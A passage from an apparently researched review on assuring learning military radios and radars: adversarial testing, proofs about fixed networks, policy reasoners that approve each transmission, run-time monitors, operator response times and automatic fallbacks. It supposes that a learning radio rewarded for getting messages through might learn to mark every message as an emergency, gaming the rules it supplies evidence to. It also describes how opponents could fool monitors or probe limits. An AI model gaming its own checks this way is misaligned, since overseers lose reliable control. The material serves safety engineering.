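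*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes wind farm controllers trained against adversaries that falsified sensor readings. Three training methods produced adversaries of different strengths, so a controller's score depended partly on which adversary it faced. With one method, the controller lost its ability to work with accurate readings after the eighth round of training. Testers should therefore repeat the ordinary tests after a system has learned from an opponent.

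However, learning from one opponent can also help against the next. *From Player to Master* (2026) tested an AI agent that kept a memory of its games. The agent played five games of poker against one opponent, then five against another, without clearing its memory. It scored 3.26 in the last five. Against the same second opponent, an agent with the same memory method but no earlier games scored 2.03, and an agent with no memory scored −1.36. This suggests that the problem isn't inevitable, at least over a few games. Radar testers could use the same design by changing the jammer partway through without resetting the radar.

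They could also use a large pool of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compared every pair of training methods in a laser tag game. It matched ten agents trained with one method against ten trained with the other on 13 levels that the agents hadn't seen, which makes 1,300 combinations per pair. Methods based on self-play led early in training, but a method that concentrated on difficult combinations of opponent and level soon overtook them.

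A large pool of test opponents makes it less likely that a system passes because it happened to suit one of them. But the pool contains only opponents that the testers could build, and a real opponent will probably keep its algorithm secret.

### Proofs that cover every opponent

A proof can avoid this problem by covering every input within a stated range. The proof then holds whether an opponent chooses those inputs by a script or by learning. Amir and colleagues produced proofs of this kind for Aurora.

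Aurora is a small neural network. It has 1,537 adjustable numbers, while large modern networks have billions. Its 30 inputs are three measurements of network conditions for each of its last ten decisions. It has 48 hidden neurons and one output, which raises, lowers or maintains the sending rate.

The researchers first proved that if conditions stay excellent, Aurora will eventually raise its sending rate. They couldn't check infinitely long runs one by one, so they used a method called k-induction. A program searches for any k steps in a row, from any starting point, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never raises the rate. If it finds none, Aurora must raise the rate at least once in every k steps while conditions stay excellent, however long the run lasts.

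The search succeeded with k equal to 2 and took a few seconds. The researchers also proved that Aurora will eventually lower its rate if conditions stay poor. That proof needed k equal to 5 and took about four and a half hours on a desktop computer.

The researchers wanted to prove that Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions, but earlier work had found that it sometimes does so for a step. They instead proved a limit on how large that reduction can be.

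The proofs apply only if the measurements stay within the stated ranges, the researchers modelled the sequence of observations correctly, and Aurora's weights stay fixed. If Aurora kept learning, each update would create a new network that needed a new proof. At 1,000 updates a second, the network would change more than 16 million times during a proof that takes four and a half hours.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods that also examine a system after training has finished. In the worst case, the time needed to check even a single decision grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods give up some certainty. For one aircraft collision-avoidance task, finding every input that leads to an unsafe action took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method found about 90 per cent of them in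 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. But even in those 0.3 seconds, a radar that updates after every pulse would change 300 times.

Marzari and colleagues treat systems with strategic opponents as an open problem. A proof about a single decision can cover every input, but many failures build up over a sequence of decisions. To rule those out, engineers usually need a model of how the system's surroundings respond, and a learning opponent is particularly hard to model.

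We have found no proof of this kind for a learned radio or radar policy. The nearest example is Aurora, which controls internet traffic rather than choosing radio frequencies. A similar proof might be possible for a radio policy of about the same size if its weights were fixed. For much larger models, Zheng and colleagues recommend focusing proofs on smaller components with clear specifications, which is also the reason for certifying a policy reasoner separately.

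Mathematicians can also prove things about the learning process itself, such as the regret bound for Liu and colleagues' radar, which still holds when the radar changes. This is close to what Haigh is asking for, although low regret doesn't guarantee good performance.

### Test evidence with an expiry date

Because some evidence about a changing system can only come from using it, Richard and colleagues suggest treating approval as a continuing decision. The approving authority would decide in advance when the test evidence expires, and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also recommend certifying narrower claims, for example that a system works in a particular role under stated conditions, or that its results vary between runs by no more than a set amount.

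Developers of self-driving cars already limit their claims in this way, for example to certain roads, speeds and weather. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to specify because an opponent is trying to change them. Their proposals remain untested in military command. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as a research challenge.

One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the authority certified it. Testers would regularly give this copy recorded inputs from real missions and compare its responses with those of the system in use. For a radar, this would show how much its strategy had changed since the test. It wouldn't show which version was better, because the jammer in the recording was responding to the radar in use and would have responded differently to the frozen copy.

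Another proposal is to authorise a limited range of changes in advance. For the two-frequency radar, an authority might accept the original test results as long as the radar uses each frequency between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the radar could go from 50 per cent to outside that range in nine pulses, so its approval could expire nine milliseconds into a mission. Only an automatic check would detect this in time.

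## Can fixed limits on transmission hold whatever the system learns?

Limits on things like frequency and power can hold whatever the system learns, if a separate component checks each transmission before the radio sends it. This component, the policy reasoner, applies human-written rules and doesn't learn, so engineers can certify it once. The limits fail if a signal can reach the transmitter without approval, or if the reasoner receives false information. Even when they hold, they can't prevent every harm, because transmissions that are acceptable one at a time can do damage together, and a learning opponent can discover the limits and exploit them.

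### How a radio asks for permission

The design comes from neXt Generation (XG), a DARPA programme of the 2000s that aimed to let military radios use frequencies when the licensed users weren't transmitting. Marshall (2005), in *XG Communications Program Information Briefing*, describes the goal as a tenfold increase in access to spectrum. The radios would have to choose frequencies for themselves, so licensed users needed some assurance that the radios wouldn't interfere with them.

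*Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2006) divides such a radio into four main parts. Sensors measure the surrounding signals, and a transceiver sends and receives. A strategy reasoner decides what to try to transmit, so in a learning radio it is the part that learns. A policy reasoner holds the rules currently in force and checks each proposed transmission against them.

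Suppose the strategy reasoner selects 405 MHz for a transmission. It sends the policy reasoner a request that describes the radio, the proposed transmission, and evidence such as the radio's location and recent sensor readings. The policy reasoner can approve the request, refuse it, or list conditions the radio must meet to get approval. If the request left out the power, for example, the condition might be a maximum of 10 watts. The strategy reasoner could then choose 8 watts and send a new request, or try another frequency. The radio must not transmit until the policy reasoner approves a request.

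The first version could only answer yes or no, so a refused radio got no information about what to change. Sherman, Comba and colleagues (2010), in *A Cognitive Policy Management Framework for DoD*, suggest adding a "no, because" reply that lists the rules the transmission would break.

The policy reasoner keeps no memory of earlier requests. Wilkins and colleagues designed it this way because a reasoner with memory could have an unlimited number of internal states, which might make it nearly impossible to verify.

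### Writing the rules

Wilkins and colleagues write the rules in CoRaL, a language based on formal logic. Each rule starts with "allow if" or "disallow if", followed by a condition. The rules describe which transmissions are acceptable, and the radio works out how to find one. If a radio can't interpret a term in an "allow" rule, it gets no approval under that rule, so it loses a chance to transmit but causes no interference.

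A rule for a radio operating near a field hospital might look like this in plain English:

```
allow if
    the whole signal lies between 400 and 410 MHz
    and the power is at most 10 watts
    and location evidence puts the radio more than 5 km from the hospital
    and the time is before 18:00
```

Researchers have tested rules with each of these elements. For a conference in Dublin, Denker, Elenius and colleagues wrote rules that limited frequency, power and distance from the city centre (*Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing*, 2007). Ramanathan and Partridge tested a rule that expired at midnight and another that closed a narrow strip inside a permitted band (*Next Generation (XG) Architecture and Protocol Development (XAP)*, 2005).

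The table shows how the field hospital rule would deal with several things a radio might learn to do.

| Learned behaviour | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the power to overcome jamming | 405 MHz, 40 W, 12 km away, 15:00 | Refuse |
| Escape to a clear frequency outside the band | 415 MHz, 8 W, 12 km away, 15:00 | Refuse |
| Transmit from a good position near the hospital | 405 MHz, 8 W, 3 km away, 15:00 | Refuse |
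| Keep using a frequency that has worked all day | 405 MHz, 8 W, 12 km away, 18:05 | Refuse |
| Drop strong encryption because the link then works better | 405 MHz, 8 W, 12 km away, 15:00 | Approve |
| Follow a regular pattern that a jammer can predict | 405 MHz, 8 W, 12 km away, 15:00 | Approve |

The rule doesn't mention encryption, so it doesn't stop an opponent from teaching the radio to use a weaker kind. The rule could include a condition for this, and Wilkins and colleagues planned to look at security rules, but someone has to think of the problem first. A ban on predictable patterns would be harder to add, because a pattern shows up only over many transmissions and the reasoner checks one request at a time.

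Small details in how a rule is encoded can also change what it allows. Wilkins and colleagues translate "allow transmission between 5180 MHz and 5250 MHz" into a condition on the centre frequency alone. A signal 20 MHz wide and centred on 5250 MHz would meet that condition, even though half of its width would be outside the band. Denker and colleagues describe a rule that allows certain frequencies during a special event, but only if the radio is in a particular region. Their printed code joins the two conditions with "or", so either would be enough. This may be only a slip in the paper, but a policy reasoner would enforce the code as written.

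### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has two steps:

transmissions sent ⊆ transmissions approved ⊆ transmissions that satisfy the active rules

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left also belongs to the group on its right. The radio's strategy doesn't appear in this chain, so the guarantee holds whether the strategy is good, bad or the result of an opponent's manipulation. Unlike the proofs about Aurora, this proof doesn't have to be redone when the strategy changes.

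The left-hand step works only if the strategy reasoner can't bypass the policy reasoner. *Securing Cognitive Radios with a Policy Enforcer and Secure Inter-component Transport Mechanisms* (Thakkar, 2010) proposes a separate enforcer that blocks any transmission the active rules don't permit, even if an attacker controls the strategy software.

The right-hand step requires the policy reasoner to work correctly and its inputs to be true when the radio transmits. An approval can go out of date if the radio moves to within 5 kilometres of the hospital or the clock passes 18:00. *Testing of Policy Based Dynamic Spectrum Access* lists changes of position and time among the disturbances a laboratory test should create, since either can change which policy applies.

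The XG design has a weakness if the strategy reasoner learns. The policy reasoner has no memory, so Wilkins and colleagues make the strategy reasoner supply any facts the policy reasoner needs about the current situation. The component being controlled therefore provides the evidence for its own requests. One sample policy in Arkoudas, Chadha and Chiang's *An Application of Formal Methods to Cognitive Radios* allows transmissions marked as emergencies. If a radio were rewarded for getting messages through and could set that mark itself, it might learn to mark every message as an emergency, even if no opponent deceived it.

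A safer design would take the location, time and emergency status from parts of the radio that the learner can't alter. Ramanathan and Partridge's version partly does this, since its policy reasoner can get values directly from an "accredited kernel", a part of the radio that an authority has checked.

### Certifying the parts separately

In older radios, the limits are part of the device's software, so changing either the limits or the rest of the software may mean certifying both again. Wilkins and colleagues propose certifying the policy reasoner once and each policy once, then testing whether each type of radio responds correctly to the reasoner's replies. With 20 types of radio and 10 policies, this would take 31 certifications and tests, compared with 200 if every combination of radio and policy were certified separately.

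This matters even more for a radio that learns, because the certifying authority wouldn't need to know what strategy the radio had learned. The authority would still have to check that the radio always obeys a refusal, which is a much narrower question than whether it always behaves well.

Certifying each policy separately isn't enough if several apply at once, because combining them can have effects that aren't obvious from reading each one alone. Arkoudas and colleagues combine two policies by allowing a transmission if either policy allows it and neither forbids it. Their emergency policy allows emergency transmissions on any frequency and forbids all transmissions above 25 dBm, or about 0.3 watts. Combined with the field hospital rule, it would let a radio send emergency messages from right beside the hospital. It would also cut the limit for ordinary messages from 10 watts to about 0.3.

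A "disallow" rule for the area around the hospital would solve the first problem, because it overrides every "allow" rule. Another option is to combine the policies in advance and certify the result. VIStology's *Policy as Data*, the company's account of a prototype from 2021, describes a system that keeps only one policy active at a time.

Sherman and colleagues question how far engineers can separate the two reasoners in practice. They cite field results suggesting that radios may not decide in time unless the strategy and policy reasoners work closely together, and they recommend a logical separation that the software itself need not follow. That may be necessary for speed, but it weakens the case for certifying the reasoners separately. If they share code or memory, a fault in the learning part could affect the part that is supposed to limit it.

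### How quickly can a reasoner answer?

A policy reasoner can easily check a few numbers against a rule, but it takes longer when many rules apply at once or when it has to work out what would make a refused request acceptable. *Policy Reasoning for Spectrum Agile Radios* (Deshpande, 2010) describes BRESAP, a reasoner that does most of this work in advance.

BRESAP turns the rules into a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For the field hospital, the questions would be whether the signal is inside the band, whether the power is at most 10 watts, whether the radio is far enough away, and whether it is before 18:00. BRESAP would approve the request if all four answers were yes and refuse it otherwise. It merges the diagrams for all the policies into one before the radio needs an answer, so checking a request means following a single path. After a refusal,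 BRESAP can also search for the easiest changes the radio could make to get approval.

Building a diagram can be slow, because each extra question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. Deshpande's version could handle policies with at most 22 to 24 questions, and 24 questions have almost 17 million combinations. The diagram also doesn't account for arithmetic. It treats "is the power below 10 watts?" and "is the power above 25 watts?" as unrelated, so BRESAP needs extra rules specifying that the answers can't both be yes.

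Arkoudas and colleagues avoid this with a solver that handles logic and arithmetic together. It looks for values that fit the request and meet an "allow" condition without meeting a "disallow" condition. If it finds some, it approves the request and fills in anything the radio left out.

| Reasoner | Test | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ramanathan and Partridge | 28 policies | 55 milliseconds |
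| Ramanathan and Partridge | 86 policies | 234 milliseconds |
| Denker and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers | About 5 milliseconds |
| Later CoRaL reasoner, cited by Arkoudas and colleagues | 11 policies, with conditions returned | 58 seconds |
| Deshpande | Up to 15 realistic policies, after a refusal | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Arkoudas and colleagues | More than 50 complex policies | A fraction of a second |

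These figures come from tests with different computers and rules, so they are only a rough guide. The 58-second result shows that returning conditions can take a long time. That reasoner's reply contained 75 conditions, which a simple radio could hardly have used.

Taking five milliseconds per check was fast enough for XG, whose radios usually had a few hundred milliseconds to leave a frequency when another user appeared. That is too slow for checking each pulse from Liu and colleagues' simulated radar as it comes up, but the reasoner could check all 81 possible pulses in advance in about 0.4 seconds. The radar could then learn freely among the approved pulses until its location, the time or the rules changed. Thakkar's enforcer also stores earlier answers, and it records the policy behind each one so that old approvals aren't reused after the rules change.

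VIStology's prototype gives the radio the permitted ranges of place, time, frequency and power, instead of judging one proposal at a time. A learner could then choose within those ranges, but something would still have to block transmissions outside them. VIStology gives no timings for the system.

### Field tests

In August 2006, vehicles carried XG radios around Fort A.P. Hill, a US Army base in Virginia, where older radios were already using some of the same frequencies. Denker and colleagues report that the XG radios left those frequencies so quickly that the older ones were unaffected. However, the XG radios used a simpler policy reasoner from Shared Spectrum Company, while SRI's CoRaL reasoner ran separately on recorded data. Arkoudas and colleagues point out that Shared Spectrum Company gave no details about the correctness of its simplified reasoner, which matters because certifying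 one reasoner doesn't protect a radio that runs another.

*Experimental Field Test Results on Feasibility of Declarative Spectrum Management* (Perich, Foster and colleagues, 2008) describes later tests of a system that restricted radios by frequency, time and place. Interference Technology's *Company Successfully Demonstrates Enhanced Frequency Agile Military Radios* reports a demonstration in the Arizona desert with the software installed on tactical radios already in service. According to *Efficient Dynamic Spectrum Access Implementation* (Perich, Morgan and colleagues, 2010), the technology also lets network operators change spectrum assignments after deployment.

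These tests are good evidence that rule-based limits can work on real radios, but weaker evidence of how well the limits would hold against an opponent. The older radios at Fort A.P. Hill were being used to communicate, and nobody had designed them to exploit the XG radios' rules.

### Rules that depend on the senses

In one of Wilkins and colleagues' examples, a rule allows a radio to transmit at up to 10 milliwatts if the strongest signal it detects is at most −80 dBm, a hundred-millionth of a milliwatt. An opponent can silence this radio by sending it a signal slightly above that limit, because the rule then requires the reasoner to refuse every request to transmit.

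The opposite mistake is worse for the people the rule protects. If a hill blocks a licensed user's signal, the radio detects nothing and the reasoner approves a transmission that may interfere with that user.

Limits on frequency and power are more robust, because they depend mainly on the radio's own settings. Limits on location and time fall in between, because radios often get both from satellite navigation, which an opponent can jam or fake. The field hospital rule requires evidence that the radio is far enough away, so a radio that loses its position has to stop transmitting. The rule would still fail if a false signal made the radio calculate its distance as 12 kilometres when it was only 3. The most important limits should probably depend as little as possible on anything the opponent can influence.

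### Harm from permitted transmissions

Suppose a rule limits each radio's interference at the hospital to a tenth of what the hospital's receivers can tolerate. If 30 radios transmit at that limit on the same frequency, their combined interference will be three times the tolerable level, even though each reasoner correctly approved its own radio's request.

Planners could divide the limit by 30 instead of 10, but in open space this would shorten each radio's range by about 42 per cent, even when few others were transmitting. Learning radios are also likely to operate close to the limits, because more power often earns a higher reward. A safety margin based on how people normally use radios could therefore be too small.

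A single radio can cause a similar problem over time through a series of short transmissions. Each is acceptable by itself, but together they can keep a channel busy and shut out a friendly radio that waits for silence. Requests in CoRaL can include a maximum time on and a minimum time off, but a policy reasoner without memory can't check whether the radio kept to those limits last time. An enforcer that counted transmissions could check this, but it would be harder to verify.

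Permitted transmissions also affect what the opponent does. In the two-channel contest between a radar and a jammer, if the rules allowed both channels, the reasoner would approve every move even as the swings grew. Or a jammer might block an opponent's radio on a permitted frequency and drive it onto one that ambulances use. The jammer's rules can stop it from following, but the opponent's radio could still interfere with the ambulances' radios.

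### Protected frequencies in wartime

Armed forces had fixed limits on jamming long before policy reasoners existed. The US joint restricted frequency list divides frequencies into taboo, protected and guarded. Friendly forces must never deliberately jam taboo frequencies, such as international distress channels. They should avoid jamming protected frequencies while other friendly units need them. The opponent uses guarded frequencies, but friendly intelligence is listening to them, so a commander has to weigh the value of jamming against the loss of information.

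Taboo frequencies are easy to write as permanent "disallow" rules, and protected frequencies as "disallow" rules with an expiry time. Guarded frequencies are harder, because the value of the intelligence gathered from them may change from hour to hour. A reasoner could block jamming on them until a commander decides otherwise, but it couldn't make that decision itself.

A learning opponent may work out parts of the list without seeing it. Suppose a jammer blocks half of the opponent's transmissions on ordinary channels and none on a taboo channel. After ten successful transmissions in a row on one channel, the opponent can be fairly confident that the channel is off limits to the jammer, since this would happen on an ordinary channel only about once in a thousand tries. The opponent could then move its traffic there. The rule would still protect the distress channel from the jammer, but the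 opponent would now have a reason to use that channel.

### Loosening the rules under pressure

A commander in that position may want to remove the protection, and policy-based radios make this easy. Denker and colleagues designed their reasoner so that users can change rules immediately, without rebuilding any software, and it enforces "the currently loaded policies, whatever those might be". In one example, a radio may transmit over signals of up to −90 dBm during a special event, but up to −85 dBm, about three times as strong, during a natural disaster. Denker and colleagues acknowledge that higher thresholds make interference more likely.

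The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the rules in force at the time. Operators are likely to press for looser rules, because they can see each refused transmission but can't easily see the interference that a refusal prevented. Loosened rules could expire automatically, as in Ramanathan and Partridge's midnight example, so that someone would have to decide again to keep them. Local commanders could also lack the authority to change some limits. Any such restriction needs a secure way to distribute rules, which Ramanathan and Partridge listed as necessary but left for later.

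Software might eventually change the rules as well. Sherman and colleagues expect people to write the rules at the regulatory and planning levels, but they say the management level below those will eventually have to respond too quickly for a human to be in the loop. In 2010, they expected few or no rule changes at that level, but thought automated planning might one day change the rules in real time. The limits would then no longer be fixed, and people would have to consider what limits the software that changes them.

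### Spectrum sharing in peacetime

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service in the United States uses more centralised control. Commercial networks share frequencies around 3.5 GHz with military radars, and each commercial base station needs authorisation from a central system. When sensors detect a radar, the central system orders nearby stations to change frequency or stop transmitting. The original rules gave it up to 300 seconds to do this. NASCTN (2024), a US government testing network, planned a study of how well the arrangement works and how use of the band changes over time.

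A central system can add up the interference from many stations, which a policy reasoner on a single radio can't do. But it depends on a working connection to every station, and on operators who want to keep their authorisation. In wartime, an opponent would try to jam that connection and would ignore any order to stop transmitting. A military radio therefore needs its own policy reasoner, even if a central system sets the rules when it can reach the radio.

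People also need to find transmitters that break the rules. Communications Daily's *DOD Sees Success in Test of New Spectrum Detection Platform* (2025) reports that a US military system called OSCAR cut the time to locate interference during training from hours or days to under ten minutes. A short violation could still end before human investigators found its source.

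## Can monitors and operators step in soon enough?

An operator can stop a failure that lasts several seconds, but not one that comes and goes within a second. Automatic monitors are much faster when they can read the value they are checking, such as transmission power. To check a limit on performance, they may need hundreds of observations, and a learning system may have changed its strategy by then. A monitor can also hand control to a simpler system without waiting for a person, but in a military engagement there may be no safe behaviour to fall back on.

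### Five delays

Suppose a jammer starts to defeat a radar's strategy. The monitor has to gather enough evidence to tell a real problem from bad luck, then raise an alarm. The operator has to understand the alarm and decide what to do. The operator's command then has to take effect, which may involve sending it over a radio link to an uncrewed aircraft.

Intervention works only if these five delays add up to less than the time the problem takes to do serious harm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) makes a similar comparison for self-driving cars. It subtracts the time a driver needs to take over from the time the car allows, and calls the result the takeover buffer. If the buffer is negative, the driver can't be ready in time. A car can gain time by slowing down during the handover. Radar operators don't have this option because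 they can't slow down the jammer.

### How a run-time monitor works

*Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework from the Dutch research institute TNO. Engineers first write a specification precise enough for software to check, then ask whether the monitor can observe what the specification describes. For example, a sensor can directly measure the temperature of the electronics, but nothing in the radar directly measures how many targets it is missing.

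If the monitor can't observe something directly, engineers look for a substitute measure, such as a simulation that estimates detection performance in the current weather. If there isn't one, they look for symptoms of a violation. If they find none, they have to redesign the radar to give the monitor more data. They also decide what to record for later analysis and whether to alert the operator immediately. The monitor normally only observes, although Cox and colleagues note that it could intervene in highly unsafe situations.

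The worked example is a detector that reports one position for a target at each step. Some reports are false detections, and the specification requires 95 per cent confidence that the false detection rate is at most 0.018.

The radar doesn't know where the target really is, so the monitor uses smoothness as a substitute. It predicts the next position from the earlier ones, and the further a report is from the prediction, the more likely the monitor considers it to be false. If it knew for certain that f of n detections were false, and had no prior view of the rate x, the probability of each possible rate would be proportional to

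x^f × (1 − x)^(n − f)

The confidence is the share of this curve that lies below 0.018. Because f is unknown, the monitor averages the curves for every possible value of f, weighted by how likely each value is.

Cox and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated track of 1,000 detections, of which 8 were false. The false-detection rate was less than half the limit, but the monitor needed about 800 detections to reach 95 per cent confidence. Until then, it would have warned the operator that the requirement wasn't met, although the detector was working properly.

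Better knowledge of which detections are false would hardly help. With 8 known errors, the formula still requires about 800 detections, and even with no errors it requires 164. Cox and colleagues say that real applications need a method that works with fewer detections.

At one detection per pulse, the radar that Liu and colleagues simulated would produce 800 detections in 0.8 seconds. A rotating radar that detects the target once every four seconds would take 53 minutes to produce the same number.

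An opponent may also be able to fool the substitute measure by turning a real target sharply, which makes its reports look false, or by using a jammer to fake a smooth track, which makes the fake reports look true.

### Evidence about an abandoned strategy

The calculation assumes that the false detection rate stays constant. Suppose a radar makes 1 false detection in 700, then changes its strategy and makes 7 in the next 100. The total is 8 in 800, so the monitor would barely reach 95 per cent confidence that the radar meets the specification. But the new strategy has a false detection rate of 7 per cent, nearly four times the limit.

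Restarting the count after every change avoids this mistake but may leave too little evidence. In the two-channel contest with a learning rate of 0.1, one side or the other soon starts changing channel about every 140 pulses. If each pulse gave one detection, a monitor that restarted its count at each change would never reach 95 per cent confidence, even if every detection were correct.

A monitor inside the radar can check the strategy directly. To confirm that the radar uses each channel between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, it only has to read the current probabilities and needs no statistics. However, a strategy within its limits may still perform badly against a new opponent.

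### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A monitor that needs less evidence can raise an alarm sooner, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks detections in blocks of 100, at 1,000 detections a second, and counts the false ones without error. The table shows how four alarm thresholds would perform if the false detection rate is normally 0.8 per cent and then rises at the start of a block.

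| False detections that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 5% | Average delay if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 11 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 | 76 seconds | 0.18 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 0.26 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The strictest threshold makes false alarms about 300 times rarer. It adds only 0.15 seconds to the delay for a large change, but more than six seconds for a small one. A false alarm every two seconds might be acceptable in an automatic system if reacting to it did little harm, but an operator would soon ignore the alarms.

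The alarm should also come before the system runs out of ways to compensate. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe an uncrewed boat that keeps its speed by running its engine harder when seaweed fouls the propeller. An operator who sees only the speed notices nothing until the engine reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams want the display to show that the automation is compensating and how quickly the problem is growing. A radar display could also show how much extra power or how many frequency changes the radar needs to keep tracking a target.

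### How quickly people respond

The most relevant experiment comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues asked 29 people to watch a display loosely modelled on the US Navy's Aegis combat system. About every 30 seconds, simulated jamming made one hostile track disappear for one to four seconds. Participants pressed a pedal when it vanished and again when it returned.

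Participants took an average of 0.70 seconds to respond when this was their only task, and 1.08 seconds when they also had to report which areas of the screen contained hostile tracks. They responded correctly 96.5 per cent of the time with two hostile tracks to watch, but only 78.3 per cent of the time with six. Adding hundreds of friendly tracks to the display reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 79.7 per cent.

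The participants were not trained operators, and professionals might do better. But the participants knew what to look for and had only one possible response. A real operator would also have to work out whether the track had disappeared because of jamming, a fault or the learning system's own choice of signal, and then choose a response.

Studies of self-driving cars include more of this process. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event. Liang and colleagues report that its 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people take when they don't need to hurry. Response times are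 also skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, another review, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to a 64.7 per cent shorter takeover time. A good alarm could therefore save an operator more time than a slightly faster monitor would.

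Hurrying people can also make them less accurate. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent, mainly because participants missed more of the items they were looking for.

### Adding up the delays

The table combines these figures for the simulated radar. The times for displaying the alarm and carrying out the command are assumed values for equipment on the operator's own ship. The figure from driving covers understanding, deciding and making the first movement.

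| Delay | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 0.8 seconds | 800 detections, one per pulse |
| Raising the alarm | 0.1 seconds | Assumption |
| Understanding and decision | 2.7 seconds | Average for drivers |
| Effect | 0.1 seconds | Assumption |
| Total | 3.7 seconds | |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the two sides in the two-channel contest would go through six or seven wide cycles in that time. An operator who tried to correct the radar's choice of channel would be responding to a situation that had already reversed several times.

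With a learning rate of 0.01, the same operator would have plenty of time to notice a trend. If the radar's use of one channel first peaked at 60 per cent, the peaks would grow to only about 62 per cent in 3.7 seconds. The operator still couldn't correct each cycle, which lasts about 0.6 seconds, but could stop the learning long before the swings became dangerous.

A faster monitor would help only a little, since the human part takes up nearly three quarters of the total time. ARI, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that people need at least about three seconds to develop even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers, so they are only a rough guide for radar operators.

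### Supervising a system that is usually right

The average driver in these studies was waiting for something to happen. But an operator may have to watch for hours while the automation works well, and attention tends to fade. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that US investigators named automation complacency, a form of excessive trust, as a major factor in the first death they investigated involving a self-driving car. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found complacency in both experts and novices, and that training did little to remove it.

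In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when automation fails without an alarm. They had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The automation resolved conflicts between aircraft for half of the students, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to them. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and fix themselves.

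The two groups fixed a similar share of the missed conflicts, but the group with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer. Participants were also less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload rose. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each point their workload was above their own average on a ten-point scale. Tiredness also lowered the odds, but by less.

Greater trust in the automation was associated with more successful interventions, which seems to contradict the idea that trust makes people careless. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become better at predicting when the automation would fail. Predicting failures would be much harder with a learning radar, because its weaknesses change.

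The 12.1 seconds came from students in a slow-moving simulation, so it is a poor guide to the exact delay in electronic warfare. But even a tenth of that would delay the response by more than 1,200 pulses.

Automating a task also creates new work for people. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* makes this point about systems that include electronic self-protection equipment, where someone still has to check that the automation is working. If that person also has to track targets, the results from Fox and colleagues suggest that they will check more slowly.

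### Automatic fallback

If a person can't respond in time, a monitor can trigger a response that people chose in advance. One common design has a learning controller, a simpler and thoroughly tested controller, and a switch between them. The learning controller operates until the system crosses a set bound, and then the switch gives control to the simpler controller. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study suggesting that automation may be better at handling time-critical failures, while people should handle most others.

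In the two-channel contest, the bound could be 70 per cent use of either channel, and the fallback could be to stop learning and use each channel half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a radar that starts by using one channel 60 per cent of the time reaches the bound in less than a fifth of a second. The switch could act before the next pulse, but an operator who needed 3.7 seconds would act after the radar had spent most of that time almost entirely on one channel or the other.

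The bound has to leave room for error. If the danger begins at 75 per cent and the strategy can move 2 percentage points between checks, a bound at 70 per cent works, but one at 74 is too high because the strategy could pass 75 before the next check. Engineers also need to test the switch and the simple controller together, because a controller that works well from a normal start may fail if it takes over during a crisis.

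TNO's framework can run two versions of radar software at once. The stable version controls the radar while a new one processes the same data in the background, and monitors flag unexpected results. This suits software that only interprets echoes. But a new waveform has to be transmitted before anyone can see how it performs, so Cox and colleagues suggest trying such changes briefly during non-critical operation, or on ships in training.

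An opponent may also find the bound and, if it does better against the simple controller, can try to push the learner over it. The system could also flip back and forth between the learner and the simple controller if it returned to learning as soon as conditions improved. Requiring an operator to approve the return would prevent this and give the operator a decision that can wait several seconds.

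### When no fallback is safe

For a civilian radio that borrows a licensed user's frequency, the safe fallback is usually to stop transmitting. But a warship that switches off its radar during a missile attack may not detect the next missile, and an aircraft whose jammer stops may become visible to the radar it was hiding from.

A well-tested waveform keeps the radar working, but it may be the one the opponent knows best. The opponent could have recorded it years ago and prepared a response. Choosing at random among several tested waveforms would make the radar less predictable, but the opponent might have prepared for all of them. Few real contests have a fallback as simple as using two identical channels equally.

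The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how a fallback can go wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still select targets, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

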